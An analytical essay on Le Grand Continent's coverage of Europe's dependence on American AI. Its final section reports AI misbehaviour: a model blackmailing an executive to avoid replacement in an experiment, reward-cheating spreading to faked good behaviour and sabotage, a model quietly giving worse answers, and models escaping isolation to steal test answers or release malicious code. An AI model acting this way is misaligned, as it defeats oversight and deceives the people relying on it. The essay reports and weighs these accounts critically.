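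Le Grand Continent's parent think tank calculated in *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) that the cost of training a model multiplies by about 2.4 each year, and that Europe had just 4% of the world's computing power for AI. After three years at that rate, training a model would cost nearly fourteen times as much.

A French laboratory at the frontier would have made a real difference on 12 June, because it would have offered something close to what Anthropic had to withdraw. The economist Julien Pillot doubts that it would have made France independent. Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l'IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026) summarises his objections as reliance on foreign technology, a shortage of money and the likelihood that American giants would capture the value. France's current efforts support the first objection. According to the headline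 of Euronews' *IA : face aux États-Unis et à la Chine* (2026), the country is finding its own way "avec l'aide de Nvidia" (with Nvidia's help), and Nvidia is the American company that dominates AI chips.

However, a cutoff of chips would take effect more slowly than the loss of a hosted model. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but after a ban on chip exports, the machines already delivered would keep running, and the effects would build over months or years as they aged. Funding is the more doubtful step, because private investors would have to commit hundreds of billions before the laboratory had a product to sell, in a market where the leaders are already well ahead.

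The review's own reporting gives a reason to question whether France needs to spend so much. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, published on 6 October 2026, reported that a new model from the French company Mistral had made France third in the world for the power of its AI. But the ranking doesn't measure how far France is behind the first two countries, which is all that matters to a customer who needs the abilities of Mythos.

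A week later the review printed a still more demanding programme. Olessa-Daragon (2026), in *La vassalisation cognitive est une menace existentielle*, defines cognitive sovereignty as a state having its own structures for producing intelligence, together with the ability to protect its population from "cognitive war" meant to degrade its rationality. He argues that this goes well beyond economics, and he asks for three things:

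- frontier models, data centres and chips;
- a population trained in critical thinking, so that it does not depend on AI;
- the means to monitor, detect and stop attacks on people's reasoning.

Making chips would add to a bill like Prométhée's. Training minds would cost much less, and it is the only proposal from these authors that would have helped on 12 June without a replacement model, because people who can still do the work themselves lose less when a tool disappears. The third demand is irrelevant to that day, because nobody was attacking anyone's reasoning. It is also the weakest part of the programme, since a government that polices attacks on rationality must first decide which opinions are irrational. Draghi expressed the underlying worry more modestly in Hamburg in December, saying that AI raises new questions about "notre capacité à faire nos propres choix" (our capacity to make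 our own choices).

### Sharing open models

Martin Tisné had argued the opposite in February, before the American order. Tisné (2026), in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI*, divides AI into layers: chips and cloud services, models, data, and applications. He writes that only the United States and China can hope to control all of them, and that other countries should not want to. He proposes that these countries build shared open components that anyone may use, study, modify and pass on. He takes the term "non-aligned" from the Non-Aligned Movement of states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs, and counts France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco among the countries with a common interest.

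For Tisné, sovereignty therefore means resilience rather than full ownership, so countries should pool whatever components they can and keep for themselves only those they are able to own. A country that has downloaded an open model keeps it whatever the Commerce Department decides, a protection that Fable's users lacked. He gives no total cost, but his priorities are data and open-source software, which cost far less than computing power.

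His case depends on the claim that AI models are becoming commodities, so that for most public uses it hardly matters who made them. The events of June partly support this. Anthropic protested that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government. Most customers still had Anthropic's older models, so an open alternative would have made little difference to them that day. An alternative would matter much more if a future order covered every model.

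Tisné concedes "important differences at the frontier", though, and the EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to frontier models. A hospital can use an open model to summarise letters, but an agency trying to find unknown holes in its own software before an attacker does wants the best model available. Non-alignment is also politically difficult because, as Chatham House notes, many countries that avoid American systems choose Chinese open models. Beijing cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded, but it can influence whether the next one is open.

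### Whether good behaviour helps

In *After the Paris AI Summit*, written for the review during the February 2025 summit, Cori Crider of the Open Markets Institute argues that Europe should stop appeasing Washington and the large technology companies. She compares these companies to rainforest trees whose roots strangle their host, which in this case is the American state. She writes that most European leaders hesitated to challenge the alliance between Trump and Musk because they hoped to avoid an economic confrontation, and names the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, as one of the few exceptions.

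The June order supports Crider on one point, since the EU had negotiated patiently and still lost access along with everybody else. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the ban covered Britain "and every other non-American on Earth", so being an ally did not help. But the order fits badly with Crider's picture of a state controlled by its technology companies, because here the state overruled one of them. Confrontation would not have brought Fable back any sooner, either. Europe has a legal instrument against economic blackmail, which Gnesotto listed among its assets, but it did not fit this case because Washington had made no demand. Crider's advice is better suited to disputes over digital rules, where America does want something from Europe.

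### What the authors disagree about, and where Gressani stands

Two remarks in the February debate on Le Nouvel Esprit Public show the main disagreement. Gnesotto put digital dependence among the things Europe cannot change today, because the money required is out of reach. Antoine Foucher answered that a country without digital independence is dependent in everything. Prométhée accepts Foucher's point and rejects Gnesotto's. Tisné largely accepts Gnesotto's, but argues that dependence need not be as bad as Foucher says if the shared parts are open. Bradford tries to accept some of each, which is the most plausible position but also the vaguest until the list is written.

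They also disagree about who should act. Prométhée is a plan for France, whereas Bradford writes about Europe and Tisné about countries on several continents. Gressani's own views are visible here. He asked Lombard whether relying on agreements between governments might hasten "l'atrophie du futur en Europe" (the withering of the future in Europe), and why he seemed uninterested in a federal solution. He said there had been surprisingly little debate about the option of a core group of the Union's six largest economies. He also asked whether the peoples of Europe should have a new role.

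These questions suggest that Gressani wants Europeans to act together and takes the idea of a federation seriously. Lombard did too, and proposed a federal state of a few countries inside the Union. None of Gressani's questions concerns AI, so they don't show that he endorses any of the four remedies. A French plan costing 620 billion euros fits poorly with his apparent preference for joint European action. The review devoted two long articles to that plan, but only two days after the second, it published Bradford's case against total sovereignty. The editors agree that vassalage is a danger but do not commit to a remedy.

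Governments have not settled how Europe should respond to its dependence on American AI either. On 3 December, the French president was still urging Europe to invest faster in AI, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l'Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026).

### Who "we" are

The review's critics ask whose independence all this would serve. Its annual summit, the Sommet Grand Continent, brings nearly two hundred guests to a grand hotel near the Matterhorn, in the Aosta Valley. One recent edition was titled "what we want". The blog letempsdessalauds points out that only participants could see the programme and the speakers' names, so outsiders could not tell who "we" were. Croatia's prime minister, Spain's foreign minister and Estonia's defence minister attended. The event had the patronage of France's president and of Italy's president, Mattarella, who is credited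 with the phrase "happy vassalisation". The corporate partners included the insurer Axa, the stock-exchange operator Euronext, the utility Veolia and the missile maker MBDA.

Some of these companies would profit from European sovereignty. Euronext gains if savings stay in European shares, and MBDA gains if European armies buy at home. Lombard, in his interview with Gressani, named MBDA as an example of successful cooperation. It is an obvious example, and nothing suggests that sponsorship influenced his choice, but readers of the review's case for European industry should know that these companies help pay for its summit. The drawbacks would fall on other people. Foucher admitted that leaving American suppliers means making the same things at a higher price and perhaps less well. Savers would carry the risk of Prométhée, and employees would have to work with what it produced.

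*Europe's New Court Intellectual* (*Liberties*, 2026) makes a related charge against Giuliano da Empoli, who presented the review's 2025 volume, though the essay concerns his own books and public appearances rather than the review. It argues that *The Hour of the Predator*, his bestseller about autocrats and technology billionaires, comforts European readers by leaving Europe's rulers almost entirely out of the story. Its best example is a discussion at Sciences Po in January 2026 with Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, where a student, not da Empoli, asked her how buying American F-35s fits with European autonomy.

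The review does publish criticism of Europe's leaders. In its pages, Lombard raised the F-35s, called the Council and the Commission weak and divided, and said that Europe's leaders had not grasped how serious the crisis was. Crider blamed most of those leaders for timidity. But this criticism is of leaders in general, and Gressani did not ask Lombard, a former economy minister, what he had done about any of it in office.

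The strongest reply to the charge of elitism came from Djaïz, who does not speak for the review. He said that opinion polls, including some the review publishes, show ordinary Europeans wanting emancipation from the United States more than their leaders do. On this view, the summit's guests are the people who most need to hear the argument, and inviting them is a way to pressure them. That is a fair defence of the diagnosis, but it helps less with the remedies, because wanting independence is different from agreeing to pay for it. Prométhée describes its debate as urgent in an election season, and France votes in 2027, so candidates could at least put the 620 billion euro proposal to the people whose savings it would use.

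## How the review handles the danger that AI escapes control

Most remedies for Europe's dependence on American AI are based on the assumption that whoever owns a model also controls it. In its series "Puissances de l'IA" (Powers of AI), Le Grand Continent also publishes people who doubt this. The French word *puissance* can mean a great power, such as a state, or the capacity to do something, so the title fits both the governments and companies that AI makes strong and the abilities of the systems themselves. The series includes news briefs, essays by outsiders and annotated documents.

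The two senses correspond to two fears. The first is that people may use AI to dominate others. In that case, the danger is the owner, whose system works as intended. The second is that an AI system may act against everybody's wishes, including its owner's. Elections, courts and competing suppliers can restrain an owner but offer little protection against a system that nobody controls.

The review sometimes describes domination in terms of lost control. The title of Olessa-Daragon's October essay calls cognitive vassalisation an "existential threat", and its summary warns that by abandoning AI to the American giants "nous sommes en train de perdre le contrôle de notre cerveau" (we are losing control of our brain). AI researchers usually reserve such phrases for machines that nobody can stop. *La bulle et le contrôle* (2026), published on 3 November, has "control" in its title, and its one-line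 summary uses the language of extended war, calling AI the new battlefield. A month later, the summary of *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026) warned that anger at AI could bring to power people who would make it an instrument of absolute domination.

### Yampolskiy's warning

The fear of losing control gets its fullest hearing in an annotated interview of 2 May, Storchan (2026), in *L’IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* Victor Storchan, who comments on AI texts for the review, presents a conversation that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had in April with the hosts of a British YouTube channel. (The Italian site Astrid hosts copies of this piece and of the Amodei and Leicht texts discussed below. All three carry the review's layout, the series header and links to its own author pages, which confirms where they come from.)

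Yampolskiy wants nobody to build a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people. He argues that developers cannot guarantee good behaviour because they train their models rather than programming them, then study the result as if it were a new animal species. A superintelligence could kill people out of indifference, he says, for instance by cooling the planet to make its computers run better. He admits that such scenarios have no basis, and offers them only to show that the system would have no built-in concern for human survival. He would keep specialised tools, such as software for cancer screening, and seek an agreement with China.

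Storchan tests these claims one at a time in his comments. He agrees that safety evaluations only set a minimum for the risk, because a model, unlike a car in a crash test, may notice the test and behave differently. He is more cautious about an Anthropic experiment that Yampolskiy's hosts bring up. Researchers gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company, where it learned that it would soon be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 96% of the tests. Yampolskiy sees this as an instinct for self-preservation, while Storchan points out that the researchers had deliberately left the model few ethical options and that nobody had observed such blackmail in real use. He also corrects Yampolskiy's claim that safety research merely adds filters, noting that some training methods change the model itself.

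Storchan disputes Yampolskiy's claim of a scientific consensus by citing two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, who reject the alarm. One of them, Yann LeCun, argues that the cleverest humans do not seek to dominate the rest. This is a weak reply because Yampolskiy imagines a machine that is indifferent to people, not one that wants to dominate them.

In his headnote, Storchan says that readers must separate AI safety ("sûreté") from AI security ("sécurité") to follow the debate. Safety protects people from a model's own dangerous behaviour, such as hiding what it has done, while security protects the model and the systems around it from attack and malicious use. The distinction is useful, but Storchan misapplies it when he places Yampolskiy "clearly" on the side of security, because Yampolskiy says that the new systems can cause harm without a malicious human. Techno-Caesarism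 does not quite fit either category, since an owner who uses a working model to dominate others has not lost control of it or had it stolen.

Yampolskiy says he would rather take his chances with the Chinese than with a machine nobody understands, because a human dictatorship is limited by the dictator's lifespan while an algorithmic one could last for ever. Storchan writes in the headnote that cooperating on these terms could mean accepting the Communist Party's control over China's population. He adds in a comment that Chinese AI rules also restrict political content, while the army pushes ahead with military AI.

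### Amodei's two aims

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has both fears. In January, the review published one of his warnings in full, with comments. In *L’intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l’humanité* (2026), dated 12 June, Storchan annotates a translation of Amodei's essay on policy for AI that improves exponentially while legislatures move slowly. Amodei wants independent bodies to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wants governments to be able to block models that fail.

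He also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. A country three years behind in AI, he writes, would be like medieval knights facing Second World War marines. He fears that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust safely to governments or companies, including his own.

Storchan's comments give evidence for the danger of losing control. He describes an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat on a scoring function also became more likely to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. He is harder on the American government than on Amodei. Amodei's proposal would let the state block a model only after an outside assessment, only for the four named risks, and with protection against political favouritism. According to Storchan, the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5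 trampled on all three conditions: it rested on oral evidence, concerned a flaw common to all frontier models and hit Anthropic alone. (The order came on the night of 12 June, so he must have added this comment after the date printed on the piece.)

Storchan questions Anthropic's own account of its caution, however. When the company kept Mythos from the public in April, it gave security as the main reason. Storchan thinks a shortage of computing power probably mattered at least as much. His evidence is Anthropic's statement that it would make Fable a standard part of subscriptions once it had the capacity. That shows computing power was tight in June, but it is weak evidence of the company's motives in April.

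Storchan's best example is a safeguard in Fable. At first the model gave worse answers to advanced questions about machine learning without telling users. Storchan writes that this was meant to hinder the spread of self-improving AI, or of Anthropic's intellectual property. After researchers protested, Anthropic admitted on 11 June that it had made a bad trade-off and promised to tell users whenever it switched them to a weaker model. The same measure could slow a dangerous technology and handicap Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders could not tell which purpose mattered more.

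### How caution makes AI scarce

Three weeks before the June order, the review published an argument that safety measures would leave other countries dependent. Leicht (2026), in *L’IA ne sera pas l’abondance, mais la rareté*, starts from the very short, entirely American list of companies that Anthropic chose to receive Mythos. OpenAI then restricted its cybersecurity model too, so a second supplier did not help anyone left off Anthropic's list.

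Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects three pressures to keep the best models scarce:

- **Security.** Developers fear that criminals will misuse a model, that spies will steal it, or that rivals will "distil" it, which means training a cheaper model on its answers.
- **Computing power.** Selling one more copy of a program costs almost nothing, but every new user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips.
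- **The American government.** Once officials supervise access for good reasons, they can also withhold it to win a trade dispute.

He sketches how a release might then work. American security agencies see the model first, and may use the flaws it finds before anyone repairs them. Trusted American companies get access next, followed by customers who pass identity checks. Everyone else gets full access only when the next generation of models has already begun the same process.

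The June restrictions supported much of this, since selected American organisations regained access to Mythos first. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so they do not show that the public must always wait for a model to become obsolete. Storchan adds that no developer has ever kept a frontier ability to itself for long. In a British government test that simulated a 32-step attack on a company, which no earlier model had completed, Mythos succeeded in six attempts out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two.

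Leicht's solutions include many more data centres, and better defences against biological weapons and hacking so that governments have less reason to restrict models. He also suggests a bargain in which American allies offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for guaranteed access. If a company broke its word, the host could cut off the power. If Washington restricted access, Leicht expects the companies to lobby against the restriction to protect their investments. This is the least certain step, because Anthropic's objections in June did not keep its models running.

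### The engineer, the incidents and the Security Council

By September the review was covering calls to slow down from inside the industry. *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026), a news brief of 9 September, reports that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company acted responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The standfirst puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming years at more than 10%, and attributes the figure to "one of Anthropic's main engineers", whom it does not name. The figure is a personal estimate, which nobody can check as they could a failure rate. The headline, "Ils jouent avec nos vies" (They are playing with our lives), comes from the accusation against the companies, so even this story about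 extinction keeps responsibility with people.

Coxon anticipated the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, and said that executives tone down their fears in public. Five days later, Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) reported that the AI giants themselves were calling for a slowdown. In *L'IA hors de sa boîte* (2026), Benjamin Pajot of the French institute Ifri looks for the strategies behind this sudden agreement and points to the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Coxon's resignation is some evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not settle Pajot's question, because a sincere warning can still lead to rules that favour the people who gave it.

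The review was less careful with numbers in its report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. On 28 September it ran the headline *Les incidents impliquant des IA se comptent en dizaines de milliers* (2026), or "Incidents involving AI number in the tens of thousands", although it added in the summary below that the real scale is unknown. The next day, Manach (2026) wrote in *Agents IA*, on the French technology site Next, that tens of thousands of incidents were under examination and that OpenAI had acknowledged attacks by its agents on American government sites. Next's wording is safer because an incident under examination may turn out to be trivial.

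Two weeks later, *La promotion par Trump de la super intelligence peine à convaincre* (2026) used these incidents as background to a story about Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence". It presented the campaign as a response to the prospect of more incidents and to the unpopularity of data centres. Only three of the fifteen company heads at a White House summit on 29 September seemed to have fully adopted the term.

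The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot (2026), gives the most detailed account of the break-ins in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, which explains why France called a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September. He writes that between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to isolate them from the internet. They entered Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. He adds that several versions of Anthropic's Claude broke into a company's systems and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot concludes that models can act outside the limits their designers intended, and that it would be naive to think governments know of every case.

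Here a minister is expressing the fear of losing control. But the editors' standfirst says the Council summoned the "maîtres" (masters) of OpenAI and Anthropic, which presents the meeting as a contest between states and companies. The editors also quote Barrot's view that the meeting began an effort at international regulation that will take time but is "irréversible". He organised the meeting, so he has an interest in saying this. The United States, home to both companies, could veto any binding decision. France could call the meeting because it presided over the Council that month and has held a permanent seat since 1945, so its influence came from its place in the postwar order rather than from its AI.

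Most of the editors' headlines and summaries in these pieces are about domination, while the detailed discussion of losing control of AI comes from Storchan and the people the review translates or invites.

### Racing and pausing

If Yampolskiy is right, a frontier laboratory in Paris would not make France safe. He says a nuclear weapon does no harm until somebody decides to use it, whereas building an uncontrollable superintelligence is enough to cause the catastrophe, whoever builds it. Opération Prométhée would add another competitor, and a laboratory with three years to catch up would be tempted to cut its testing short. A French model by itself would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face either. It might have helped defenders find the weak points first. That is a good reason to want access to such a model, but a weaker reason to join a race to build one.

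If power is the main issue, however, a pause favours whoever is ahead when it begins. A ban on training larger models would leave American companies with the best ones and stop Prométhée from catching up. Amodei's proposed tests are milder than a pause and would spare small companies. They would apply to a developer that uses more than a set amount of computation to train its models and either earns over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spends over a billion dollars a year on AI research. At its planned scale, Prométhée would soon meet these conditions.

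Storchan addresses this conflict most directly. Yampolskiy cites Amodei's willingness to slow down if competitors do the same, and Storchan comments that Amodei also supports chip controls, which are meant more to stop Beijing from speeding up than to slow the United States. He sees the same logic in China's decision to block Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded start-up Manus. But he also mentions a 2024 declaration in which the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so rivals can sometimes agree on a narrow limit without settling who leads. He does not say what Europe should do in the meantime.

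Leicht writes that, given scarcity, it makes little sense to oppose the rapid construction of data centres in order to reduce risk. He concludes this too quickly. His argument is reasonable if the danger is a criminal with a powerful model, because defenders need computing power too, but the same data centres could also bring a system nobody can control closer. The summary of Bradford's essay also takes the AI race as given, since it places the search for Europe's third way "dans la course à l'IA" (in the AI race).

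Within the French government, Barrot wants international rules for AI, while the president urges Europe to invest in it faster. The two policies would be compatible if France made its own laboratories pass the tests it wants for American ones, and committed in advance to stopping any that failed, even if a competitor was ahead.
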